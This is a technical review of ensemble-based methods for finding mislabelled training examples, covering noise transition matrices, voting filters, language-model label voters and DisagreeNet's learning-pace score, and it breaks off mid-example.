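# Finding mislabelled training examples with ensembles of classifiers, and testing such methods against loss-based and margin-based detectors

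## Wrong labels and what a detector must deliver

In supervised classification, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to sort things into classes from examples that come with answers. The examples form the training set, each example's answer is its label, and the resulting program is a classifier. Large training sets nearly always contain wrong labels. An example is mislabelled if its given label differs from its true class, and clean otherwise. The noise rate is the share of examples that are mislabelled. A detector is any procedure that scores training examples by how likely they are to be mislabelled, or flags the likely ones. One family of detectors trains an ensemble, which is a set of classifiers for the same task, and compares their predictions with the labels. This family ranges from the voting filters of the 1990s to DisagreeNet, a 2022 method for neural networks.

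### Where wrong labels come from

Careful labelling is expensive, so most large datasets get their labels in cheaper ways, such as paying crowdworkers small amounts to label images or using the search query that returned a photograph as its label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many errors such methods leave in ten standard test sets. They used a detector to flag suspect labels, then had five crowdworkers check each one, or only a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, 51% of the reviewed suspects were wrong. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (doodles). These rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the detector didn't flag.

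Full counts of label errors are rarer. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents and put its noise rate at about 10.5%. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. The original release did not define its sixteen categories, so they had to supply criteria before they could identify errors.

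The "true class" of an example is thus less definite than the definitions above suggest. Detectors treat each example as having one correct label, but annotators often disagree because the example is truly uncertain, a distinction that *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) draws explicitly. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of difficult vision benchmarks, two judges both called 35.6% of the images mislabelled, and a further 22% remained undecided. Hard and mislabelled examples overlap, and much of the difficulty with detectors lies in telling them apart.

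### What wrong labels do to a classifier

A neural network can fit wrong labels as completely as right ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only about 10% on new photographs, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

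Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the harm at more ordinary noise rates in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, their network misclassified 25.0% of the test images. The same network trained on only the clean examples misclassified 9.0%. This second model is called an oracle, because in practice users don't know which examples are clean. At a noise rate of 40%, the figures were 43.3% and 9.7%. They did not stop training early, which would have reduced the harm. The oracle at 40% was accurate despite losing two fifths of its training data, so nearly all the harm came from the wrong labels rather than from having fewer examples. Removing suspect examples can therefore improve accuracy even when some of them are clean.

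### Symmetric and asymmetric noise

Testing a detector requires knowing which labels are wrong, so most experiments start from a dataset with trusted labels and deliberately corrupt some of them, following a noise transition matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives label j. Each row therefore adds up to 1, and each diagonal entry is the probability that an example of that class is labelled correctly.

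Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, define the two usual kinds. Under symmetric noise a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With five classes and a noise rate of 20%, each of the four wrong labels gets 5%:

| True class | bird | cat | deer | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
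| cat | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| deer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| horse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Under asymmetric noise, also called pairflip noise, all the errors in a class go to one particular other class:

| True class | bird | cat | deer | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
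| deer | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| horse | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Both tables hold the same number of errors, but asymmetric noise is much harder for detectors to handle. Among a thousand photographs of birds, symmetric noise leaves 800 labelled "bird" and no more than about 50 with any other label, a ratio of sixteen to one. Asymmetric noise also leaves 800 labelled "bird", but the other 200 are all labelled "cat", so the ratio is only four to one. A network can learn such a consistent error as if it were a rule. With five classes, the right label remains the most common one for each class until symmetric noise reaches 80%, but only until asymmetric noise reaches 50%.

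Chen and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose a network trains on one half of a noisy dataset, fits it completely, and then predicts the labels of the other half. They argue that its mistakes on the unseen half will follow the same transition matrix as the labels do. Now keep only the examples whose label equals the prediction. A wrong label survives this test only if the network happens to make the same mistake, which is unlikely when mistakes scatter over many classes. With noise rate ε and c classes, the clean share of the kept examples is

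- (1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1)] under symmetric noise,
- (1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + ε²] under asymmetric noise.

For five classes, that gives 98.5% and 94.1% at a noise rate of 20%, and 90% and 69% at 40%. For a given noise rate, no other transition matrix does worse than the asymmetric one.

Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. CIFAR-100N is a version of a hundred-class photograph set with labels from crowdworkers. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of its wrong labels name a class from the same broader group as the true one, compared with about 4% if errors were spread evenly. Real errors also cluster on particular confusing images, which a matrix that depends only on the class cannot represent.

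### Logits, loss and margin

Training a network takes many full passes over the training set, called epochs. For each example, the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the given label, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The margin is the given label's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative whenever another class has a higher logit than the given label.

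Here is a photograph of a bird with the label "dog", at two made-up moments in training, with three classes to keep the sums short:

| | dog (given label) | bird (true class) | cat | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: logits | 1 | 3 | 0 | | −2 |
| Early: probabilities | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 2.17 | |
| Late: logits | 4 | 1 | 0 | | +3 |
| Late: probabilities | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.07 | |

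Early on, loss and margin both give the error away. Had the photograph carried the label "bird", the same logits would have meant a loss of 0.17 and a margin of +2. Later the network has fitted the wrong label, and neither number looks suspicious any more. (Some authors write the margin with its sign reversed, so that high values mark the suspects.)

Asymmetric noise also weakens the early signal. Pleiss and colleagues reason that if 40% of the birds are labelled "dog", the network tends to give every bird about 60% "bird" and 40% "dog". The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a correctly labelled bird has a margin of about +0.4 and a mislabelled one about −0.4. For symmetric noise with five classes, where each wrong label gets 10%, the same calculation gives margins of about +1.8 and −1.8.

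### Memorisation

Networks usually pass through the early state in that table before they reach the late one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on data with partly random labels and found that held-out accuracy peaked well before the networks had fitted the training set. The networks first learned the patterns shared by many examples, then the exceptions.

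Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* why a network learns from the clean examples before it memorizes the wrong labels. Each example influences the network in proportion to the gap between the predicted probabilities and its label. At the start the gaps are about the same for all examples, so the clean majority decides the direction of training. Once the network fits the clean examples, their gaps close and their influence fades. The gaps of the mislabelled examples have grown in the meantime, so these examples now have the most influence, and the network fits them one by one. Liu and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier separating two clusters of points, so the effect is not peculiar to deep networks. In their experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, a deep network first predicted the true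 class even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and later switched to the wrong labels.

Newer models do the same, but faster. Li and colleagues took an image network pretrained on other pictures and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with 20.3% of the labels wrong. After two epochs, its predictions differed from the given labels on 22.0% of the examples, close to the true noise rate. After forty epochs, they differed on only 0.2%, which on its own would suggest that almost all the labels were correct.

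Checking early can flag correct labels as wrong. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which the experiment counted as entirely correct, the two-epoch check marked 8.8% of the examples. Most of these are presumably hard photographs that the network had yet to learn, but some may be real errors, since Northcutt and colleagues found 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 test labels wrong. Networks also only tend to learn clean examples first. They learn some mislabelled examples just as early, especially when the errors follow a pattern.

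Detectors mostly get around memorisation either by recording what happens during training or by using out-of-sample predictions, which come from a model that did not train on the example being checked. Some of the signal remains in a finished model, though. Li and colleagues recover much of it from the pattern of changes that an example would make to the network's parameters in further training. This pattern remains even when the changes are close to zero.

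### Two meanings of disagreement

Papers on ensembles use the word "disagreement" for two quantities. Disagreement with the label means a member predicts a class other than the given one. Disagreement among members means they differ in what they predict or in when they learn the label.

Suppose ten networks train on the bird with the label "dog". At epoch 5 all ten predict "bird", so they all disagree with the label but agree with each other. By epoch 20 five have memorised "dog" and five still predict "bird". Disagreement with the label has fallen by half, and the networks are as divided as they can be. At epoch 40 all ten predict "dog", and both kinds of disagreement are zero.

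Voting filters count how many classifiers disagree with an example's given label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also uses the term "label disagreement measure" in this sense, and extends it to cover loss and margin. DisagreeNet is based on an observation about how the networks in an ensemble differ from each other. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall, 2022) reports that independently trained networks learn a clean example at about the same time, but memorise a mislabelled one at different times. However, the score it computes from this is the fraction of predictions, across all networks and epochs, that match the given label. This measures average agreement with the label, so two examples can get the same score even if the networks differed much more on one than on the other.

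### A ranking, a set of flags, a noise rate

People need different outputs from a detector. A team that can recheck a thousand labels needs a ranking with the most suspicious examples at the top, but no cut-off. Someone who wants to clean a dataset automatically needs a set of flagged examples, so they must choose a threshold on the score. A buyer deciding whether to accept a batch of labels may only need the noise rate.

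A detector can be good at one of these and poor at another. Li and colleagues point out that the share of examples flagged, the obvious estimate of the noise rate, equals the true noise rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. Recall is the share of mislabelled examples that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1, the usual score for a set of flags, combines the two. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled. A detector that flags 2,000 and is right about 1,500 estimates the noise rate exactly, at 20%, because its 500 misses and 500 false alarms cancel. One that flags 1,500 and is right about 1,470 gives a worse estimate, 15%, but most people would rather delete the examples it flags, because only 30 of them are correctly labelled.

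If only the noise rate matters, a detector may be unnecessary. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a procedure that checks a random sample of labels and stops when its estimate of that rate is precise enough. On about 300,000 labelled words of news text, with a noise rate of 1.2%, the median run stopped after fewer than 300 checks.

Flagged examples can be removed, stripped of their labels, relabelled or down-weighted. Removal is simplest, but it also discards hard clean examples and can leave a training set that is too easy. Dropping only the label keeps the example for methods that learn from unlabelled data. Relabelling saves the example if the new label is right, as it usually is when a person supplies it. Pickler and colleagues assume perfect relabelling in their comparison so that the results depend only on the quality of detection. Automatic relabelling is riskier. The class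 proposed by Li and colleagues' method was the true one for between 39% and 93% of the mislabelled examples, depending on the dataset and the noise, and any clean example that gets a new label becomes a new error. Down-weighting keeps the example and its label but reduces its influence on training. MentorNet, for instance, trains a second network to set the weights. Down-weighting avoids a hard decision about any single example, but it doesn't give the user a list of errors to check.

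## Voting by classifiers that have not seen the example

A classifier trained on a wrong label may repeat it. Classifiers trained on other examples can't have memorized that label, and several of them should be more reliable than one. Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying and Eliminating Mislabeled Training Instances* (1996) built a detector on this idea to clean the training data for maps of the Earth's vegetation. Their *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) added an analysis of the detector's errors and tests on four more datasets.

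### The filter, step by step

1. Split the training set at random into n equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train m different learning algorithms on the others.
3. Have each of the m resulting classifiers predict the class of every example in the fold set aside. A classifier rejects a label if it predicts a different class.
4. Repeat this for each fold, so that every label in the training set gets m out-of-sample verdicts.
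5. Flag an example if more than half of the classifiers reject its label (a majority filter), or only if all of them do (a consensus filter).
6. Delete the flagged examples and train the final classifier on the rest.

Brodley and Friedl trained twelve classifiers, one for each combination of four folds and three algorithms. The algorithms were a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of tests on single features; a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example; and a linear machine, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Two later detectors, INCV and confident learning, also use predictions on held-out folds.

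### Error rates for independent members

A member of the ensemble rejects a clean label with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b. With more than two classes, b can be lower than the member's ordinary error rate. For example, if a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog" and a member predicts "cat", the prediction is wrong but the member still rejects the label.

Suppose that the members err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. For an odd number m of members, the filters then have these error rates:

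- The majority filter discards a clean example with a probability equal to the sum of C(m, j) aʲ (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ʲ over all j above m/2, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of m. For three members this is 3a² − 2a³.
- The majority filter keeps a mislabelled example with the probability that the same formula gives for b.
- The consensus filter discards a clean example with probability aᵐ.
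- The consensus filter keeps a mislabelled example with probability 1 − (1 − b)ᵐ.

If a and b are both below one half, the majority filter discards fewer clean examples and misses fewer mislabelled ones than a single member does. The consensus filter also discards fewer clean examples than a single member, but it misses more mislabelled ones because it keeps a wrong label if even one member predicts it.

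If three classifiers each err independently on 20% of the clean examples and 20% of the mislabelled ones, the majority filter's error rate on both groups is 3 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.008 = 10.4%. The consensus filter discards 0.8% of the clean examples and misses 48.8% of the mislabelled ones.

| | Mislabelled examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 800 | 1,800 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
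| Majority of three | 896 | 936 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Consensus of three | 512 | 72 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The two filters have almost the same F1, but the majority filter finds more errors and the consensus filter raises fewer false alarms. Someone rechecking labels by hand would check 1,832 examples to find 896 errors with the majority filter, or 584 to find 512 with the consensus filter. More than half of the majority filter's flags are false alarms, even though it is right about nine labels in ten, because clean examples outnumber mislabelled ones nine to one.

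The near-tie also depends on the noise rate and the number of members. If the members stayed equally accurate but the noise rate were 40% instead of 10%, the majority filter would have an F1 of 0.87 and the consensus filter 0.67. At 2% noise, the consensus filter would do better, with 0.54 against 0.26. With nine independent members and the original 10% noise rate, the majority filter reaches 0.91, while the consensus filter falls to 0.24 because nine members rarely all reject the same label.

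### Results on five datasets

Brodley and Friedl chose datasets whose labels involve judgement: land cover seen by satellite (3,398 locations, eleven classes), credit applications (690, two classes), patches of outdoor scenes (2,310, seven classes), patches of country roads (2,056, nine classes) and fire danger (3,833 days, eight grades). They asked experts which classes people confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and swapped labels within those pairs with a probability of up to 40%. This resembles asymmetric noise, except that labels change in both directions within a pair. Some classes belonged to no pair and others to several, so at the 20% setting the actual noise rate was between 7% and 23%.

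The table gives the error rates at that setting. The first number in each cell is the share of clean examples the filter discarded, and the second is the share of mislabelled examples it kept. The single algorithm is the one most accurate on the unfiltered data, except for the fire data, where it is the decision tree.

| | Single algorithm | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.07 / 0.42 |
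| Credit | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.07 / 0.59 |
| Roads | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.13 / 0.41 |
| Scenes | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.33 |
| Fire danger | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.36 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.36 |

The consensus filter is consistently the most cautious, as the formulas predict. The majority filter improves modestly on the single algorithm in most cases, but does worse on the credit data. The linear machine suited that dataset much better than the other two algorithms did, but they could outvote it.

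On the land-cover data at the 20% setting, the F1 scores calculated from Brodley and Friedl's reported counts are 0.47 for the single algorithm, 0.54 for majority and 0.57 for consensus. Consensus leads clearly at the 5% setting (0.49 to 0.30) and majority at the 40% setting (0.54 to 0.43), so the crossover in the arithmetic also appears in real data. All these scores are probably too low, because an example counts as mislabelled only if the experimenters corrupted it, and the original land-cover labels were far from perfect. The three maps behind those labels agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface.

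Filtering also made the final classifier more accurate. On the land-cover data, noise at the 20% setting cut the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 76.5%. The majority filter raised it to 85.0% and the consensus filter to 82.8%. The majority filter also did better on average across the datasets at high noise, which suggests that leftover wrong labels did more damage than lost clean examples. Brodley and Friedl still recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce. Letting the three classifiers vote on the final predictions without cleaning the data was no substitute for filtering, giving 80.1% on land cover at the 20% setting.

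The fire data show why accuracy alone can mislead. Each example is a day in the bush of north-west Victoria, Australia, graded from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe). Before the experimenters added any noise, the majority filter kept about 84% of the fire-free days but only 49 of the 972 days with a fire. A decision tree trained on the remaining days scored 70.6%, up from 62.0% without filtering. But roughly 70% of the test days had no fire, so a classifier that always predicted "no fire" would have done about as well. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather features can't separate the grades of fire, or that the grades are too subjective. In either case, the filter removed examples because its classifiers couldn't predict their labels, which doesn't make the labels wrong.

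Correctly labelled exceptions run the same risk on a smaller scale. A consensus filter keeps an exception if at least one of its algorithms can learn it, which is the best argument for using algorithms that work in different ways.

### Members fail together

The error formulas assume that the classifiers make mistakes independently, but on the land-cover data the three algorithms must have made many of their mistakes on the same examples. At the 20% setting, the nearest-neighbour classifier alone rejected 24% of the clean labels, while the consensus filter rejected 7%. If the classifiers were independent, the other two would each have had to reject about 54% of the clean labels to produce that 7%, and the majority filter would have rejected 41%. It rejected 20%.

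Shared mistakes help the consensus filter in one way, because it keeps a label if any member accepts it. Three independent members that each accept 24% of the wrong labels would together let 56% through, but the filter actually let 42% through. When members accept the same wrong labels, fewer wrong labels are accepted by at least one member.

The members predictably fail together, because different algorithms still train on the same wrong labels and use the same features. A borderline patch of woodland is hard for all of them to classify. Holding out a fold stops a classifier from memorising the label it has to judge, but the classifier can still learn the same error from other examples in the remaining folds.

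Systematic errors are therefore the worst case. In the scanned-document benchmark that Larson and Leach audited, the label errors came from categories with no clear boundary, so the same mistakes recur throughout the dataset. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the wrong ones with confidence. Adding voters then lets more of the errors through. If each of three classifiers accepts 70% of the wrong labels in some category, a majority accepts 78% of them even if the classifiers err independently. As Brodley and Friedl point out, a test set labelled by the same process won't reveal the problem, because a classifier that has learned the systematic errors scores well on it.

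### Choosing members and folds

Using more folds lets each classifier train on more of the examples, 75% with four folds and 90% with ten. It also requires more training runs, since the total is the number of folds times the number of algorithms. Adding algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes from the others. Brodley and Friedl also tried five algorithms, but one of the additions was a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses five neighbours instead of one, and the results followed the same pattern.

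An ensemble can also get diverse members by training a single algorithm on different subsets of the data. In *Ensemble Methods for Noise Elimination in Classification Problems*, Verbaeten and Van Assche (2003) did this with a decision-tree learner that handles logical descriptions. They used five small two-class datasets and flipped up to 40% of the labels. Some of their filters trained n trees, each on all but one of n folds. Others used bagging, which trains each tree on examples drawn at random with replacement, leaving out about 37% of the data. Every tree then voted on every example, including those it had trained on. This protects less against memorised labels than Brodley and Friedl's method, although pruning limits how much the trees can memorise.

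Adding trees to the consensus filter with bagging reduced the number of flags, since many different trees are less likely to all agree. The formulas predict this for independent members. But adding trees to the consensus filter with folds increased the number of flags, at least up to a noise rate of about 20%. Any two trees share 75% of their training data when there are five folds and 96% when there are 25, so the trees become near-copies and agree more easily. The majority filter with bagging seemed to improve as it grew, finding more of the mislabelled examples and discarding fewer clean ones. The majority filter with folds hardly changed, so extra members are worth the extra computation only if they differ from each other.

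Verbaeten and Van Assche also tried boosting, which raises the weights of examples that earlier trees got wrong so that each new tree concentrates on them. Mislabelled examples should end up with the highest weights, but many of the highest-weighted examples were clean, even though the filter had the true noise rate. When there was a lot of noise, the early trees concentrated on the wrong labels, which made the clean examples harder to classify and raised their weights for later trees.

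Training a large neural network many times takes a lot of compute, so later work on text often builds an ensemble of quickly trained classifiers on one shared model. Sweeney (2021), in *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, tested such an ensemble on MNLI, a dataset of about 400,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. She trained one language model on the whole dataset and used it to turn each pair into a list of 1,024 numbers. She then compressed these lists in ten random ways, trained a linear classifier on each compressed version, and collected votes by ten-fold cross-validation.

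The ensemble and the two rival methods each flagged around 20,000 pairs, but the ensemble's flags were the least accurate in a manually inspected sample. This is unsurprising, because all ten members depend on one language model and inherit its mistakes. That model had also trained on every label under review, so the later cross-validation did not give truly out-of-sample predictions. Similar ensembles can still help direct human checks. Sweeney reports that Reiss and colleagues (2020) used one on CoNLL-2003, a set of news texts with labelled names, and that 34% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

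Deleting flagged pairs without checking them is harder to defend. When Sweeney did so, accuracy fell for all three methods on test sentences designed to make simple rules of thumb fail, such as assuming that sentences with the same words imply each other. The filters had probably removed some of the exceptions that teach a model not to rely on such rules.

### Learning how much each vote should count

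A plain vote gives good and poor ensemble members equal weight. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, instead learn weights for eight detectors, and the weights depend on the dataset. Three of the detectors are ordinary classifiers that score a held-out example's label as more suspect when they give the label a lower probability. The others are confident learning, two methods that compare an example's label with those of similar examples, and two that look for unusual examples without using the labels.

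The weights come from a small neural network whose input is 19 properties of the dataset, such as the number of classes, their imbalance and the correlation between features. Ali and colleagues trained it on benchmark datasets with artificial label errors, where they could measure how well each detector ranked mislabelled examples above clean ones. The network learned to give better detectors higher weights. It can then compute weights for a new dataset from the 19 properties alone, without any known label errors. An example's final score is the weighted sum of its eight detector scores.

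On eight test datasets, this weighted combination of detectors was about as good on average as confident learning alone. Its F1 was more than 0.05 higher on a set of genetic variants at noise rates of 40% and 50%, but lower at every noise rate on a dataset of chess positions. The weights never reach exactly zero, so weak detectors always reduce the influence of strong ones. The two detectors that ignore the labels contributed little on most datasets.

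The artificial errors in this test were unusual. To imitate human errors, which tend to fall on borderline cases, Ali and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and changed the labels to which it gave the lowest probability. In a two-class dataset, however, changing a label that differs from the classifier's prediction makes it match the prediction. Such an error is almost impossible to detect with similar classifiers. This may partly explain why both methods did better as the noise rate rose and the errors spread to clearer cases.

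### Language models as voters

Large language models can judge a label from written instructions, without training on the dataset. Errors in the dataset then can't mislead them as they mislead a cross-validated classifier, although the models' original training text may have included a public benchmark. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) combined four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) with four wordings of the instructions, averaged the resulting probabilities, and treated a label as suspect if the average favoured another one.

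The researchers tested this on 160 examples sampled from each of four datasets, in which the label indicates whether a text is consistent with its source. Two of them then reviewed every rejected label without knowing which answer came from the dataset and which from the models.

| Dataset | Labels rejected by the models | Labels found wrong on review | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
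| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

On three of the four datasets, most rejections were the models' mistakes. Raising the threshold helps, and when the models' average confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the rejected labels were wrong. Recall is unknown because the reviewers didn't check the labels that the models accepted. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a similar hand review of disputed labels, in which many disputes were due to annotator errors but most were due to model errors.

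Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Requiring voters to agree on a replacement before flagging a label therefore protects less against their errors than it would if their wrong answers were random. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but the remaining errors might be more alike.

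Other studies have measured how much voting helps when language models do the labelling. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 over the average single model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a vote can do worse than the best single model. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

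Choosing voters for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares diverse ensembles with others of equal ability on ten benchmarks. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten, by 0.2 to 4.3 per hundred questions. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, where they also left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compares models' labels with crowdworkers' labels for harmful posts about US elections. A vote of three models generally matched the crowdworkers better than single models did, particularly when the three came from different model families. A vote of five matched them slightly less well.

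## Scoring labels by how early an ensemble learns them

Voting filters protect against memorised labels by holding examples out of training. DisagreeNet trains every ensemble member on every example and uses how long each member takes to learn the label. Shwartz and colleagues published the method in October 2022. Shwartz (2022) gave a fuller account that December in a master's thesis with the same title, *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks and the Identification of Noisy Labels*.

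### When members learn a label

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn the examples in the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of an image network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The copies started from different random weights and saw the photographs in different random orders. After a few epochs, the copies were either all right or all wrong on most photographs, and further training moved photographs from the second group to the first. A hundred networks trained on 39,000 programming questions behaved the same way. Networks rarely misclassified an example they had already classified correctly.

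Hacohen and colleagues then shuffled the labels at random, so that the networks could only memorise them. The networks learned the examples in different orders, probably because a network has to fit each wrong label separately, and when it does so depends on its random initial weights and the order in which it sees the examples.

Shwartz found both patterns in a single training set, CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. Ten networks learned most of the clean examples early and at nearly the same time, but they learned the mislabelled ones later, each at a different time.

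The measurement behind this finding is an agreement score, calculated for each example at each epoch. It is the share of members whose prediction equals the given label:

TPA(e) = (number of members that predict the given label at epoch e) / N

TPA stands for "true positive agreement", but it is the fraction of networks that predict the given label, whether or not that label is right. If seven of ten networks predict "dog" for an image of a bird labelled "dog", the TPA is 0.7.

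To judge how independently the members learn, Shwartz compared the distribution of TPA with a binomial distribution of the same average. Suppose that at some epoch the ten members match 30% of the wrong labels on average. If they learned the same labels at the same time, all ten would match the same 30% and none would match the rest. If they learned independently, with the same chance for every example, 92% of the labels would be matched by between one and five members, and almost none by all ten. For clean examples, the distribution of TPA was very far from the binomial throughout training. For mislabelled examples it was much closer but still different, so the members did not memorise wrong labels fully independently.

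A second measure, the bimodality index, describes the whole training set at one epoch:

BI(e) = √(share of examples that all members match) + √(share that no member matches)

The index reaches its maximum, about 1.41, when all members match half the examples and none match the rest. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it rose while the networks were learning mostly clean examples, then fell while they were mostly memorising wrong labels. Across datasets and types of noise, the index tended to fall along with test accuracy when networks overfit, meaning that they fit details of the training set that don't hold for new data. Without overfitting, the link between the index and test accuracy disappeared.

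But the index can fall even when the members never diverge. If all members have learned the 80% of labels that are right and none of the 20% that are wrong, the index is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34. If they then all memorise each wrong label at the same time, the index falls steadily to 1.00. If different members memorise a given wrong label at different times, the index can fall as low as √0.8 = 0.89 and then climb back to 1.00. A rise after the fall is therefore better evidence that members learn at different times than the fall itself, and Shwartz reports that such a rise sometimes follows. The comparison with the binomial distribution is more direct evidence. DisagreeNet doesn't use the index to flag examples.

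### From agreement to ELP

For flagging, DisagreeNet averages TPA over all the epochs. The result is the ensemble learning pace, or ELP:

ELP = (number of member-and-epoch pairs in which the prediction equals the given label) / (N × E)

where N is the number of members and E the number of epochs. The formula is older than DisagreeNet. Hacohen and colleagues called the same average an "accessibility score" and used it to describe how early networks learn an example. What DisagreeNet adds is its use to find wrong labels.

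Suppose five members train for ten epochs, and each keeps predicting a label once it has learned it. A member that learns the label at epoch 2 then matches it in nine epochs, while one that learns it at epoch 10 matches it in one.

| Example | Epoch at which each member learns the label | Matches out of 50 | ELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 9 + 9 + 9 + 8 + 9 = 44 | 0.88 |
| Mislabelled | 5, 9, 7, 10, 6 | 6 + 2 + 4 + 1 + 5 = 18 | 0.36 |

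If t is the average learning time, the score is (E + 1 − t)/E. If a member learns a label, forgets it and learns it again, the score counts only the epochs in which the member's prediction matches the label.

The score also depends on how long training lasts. A label learned at epoch 7 on average has an ELP of 0.40 after ten epochs, but 0.97 after 200. A cut-off from one training run therefore can't be reused for another, and DisagreeNet derives a new one from the scores each time.

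### Flagging the low scores

The complete procedure has six steps:

1. Train N networks of the same design on the whole training set, each from its own random start and with its own random order of examples.
2. Whenever an example passes through a network during training, record whether the prediction equals the given label.
3. Add up the matches for each example and divide by N × E to get its ELP.
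4. Fit a mixture of two beta distributions to all the ELP scores.
5. Find the score at which the two fitted curves cross.
6. Flag every example below that score. The share of examples flagged is the estimated noise rate.

A beta distribution is a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. The numbers a and b determine where its peak lies and how narrow it is. A mixture of two beta distributions has five numbers to fit: a and b for each curve, and the share of examples belonging to the lower one. The fit uses only the scores, without any trusted labels or the true noise rate, but it assumes that the lower curve describes the mislabelled examples and the upper one the clean examples.

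For a made-up training set of 10,000 examples with a noise rate of 20%, suppose that the clean scores follow a beta distribution with a = 8 and b = 2, which has an average of 0.8. The mislabelled scores follow one with a = 3 and b = 7, with an average of 0.3. If the height of each curve reflects its share of the examples, they cross where

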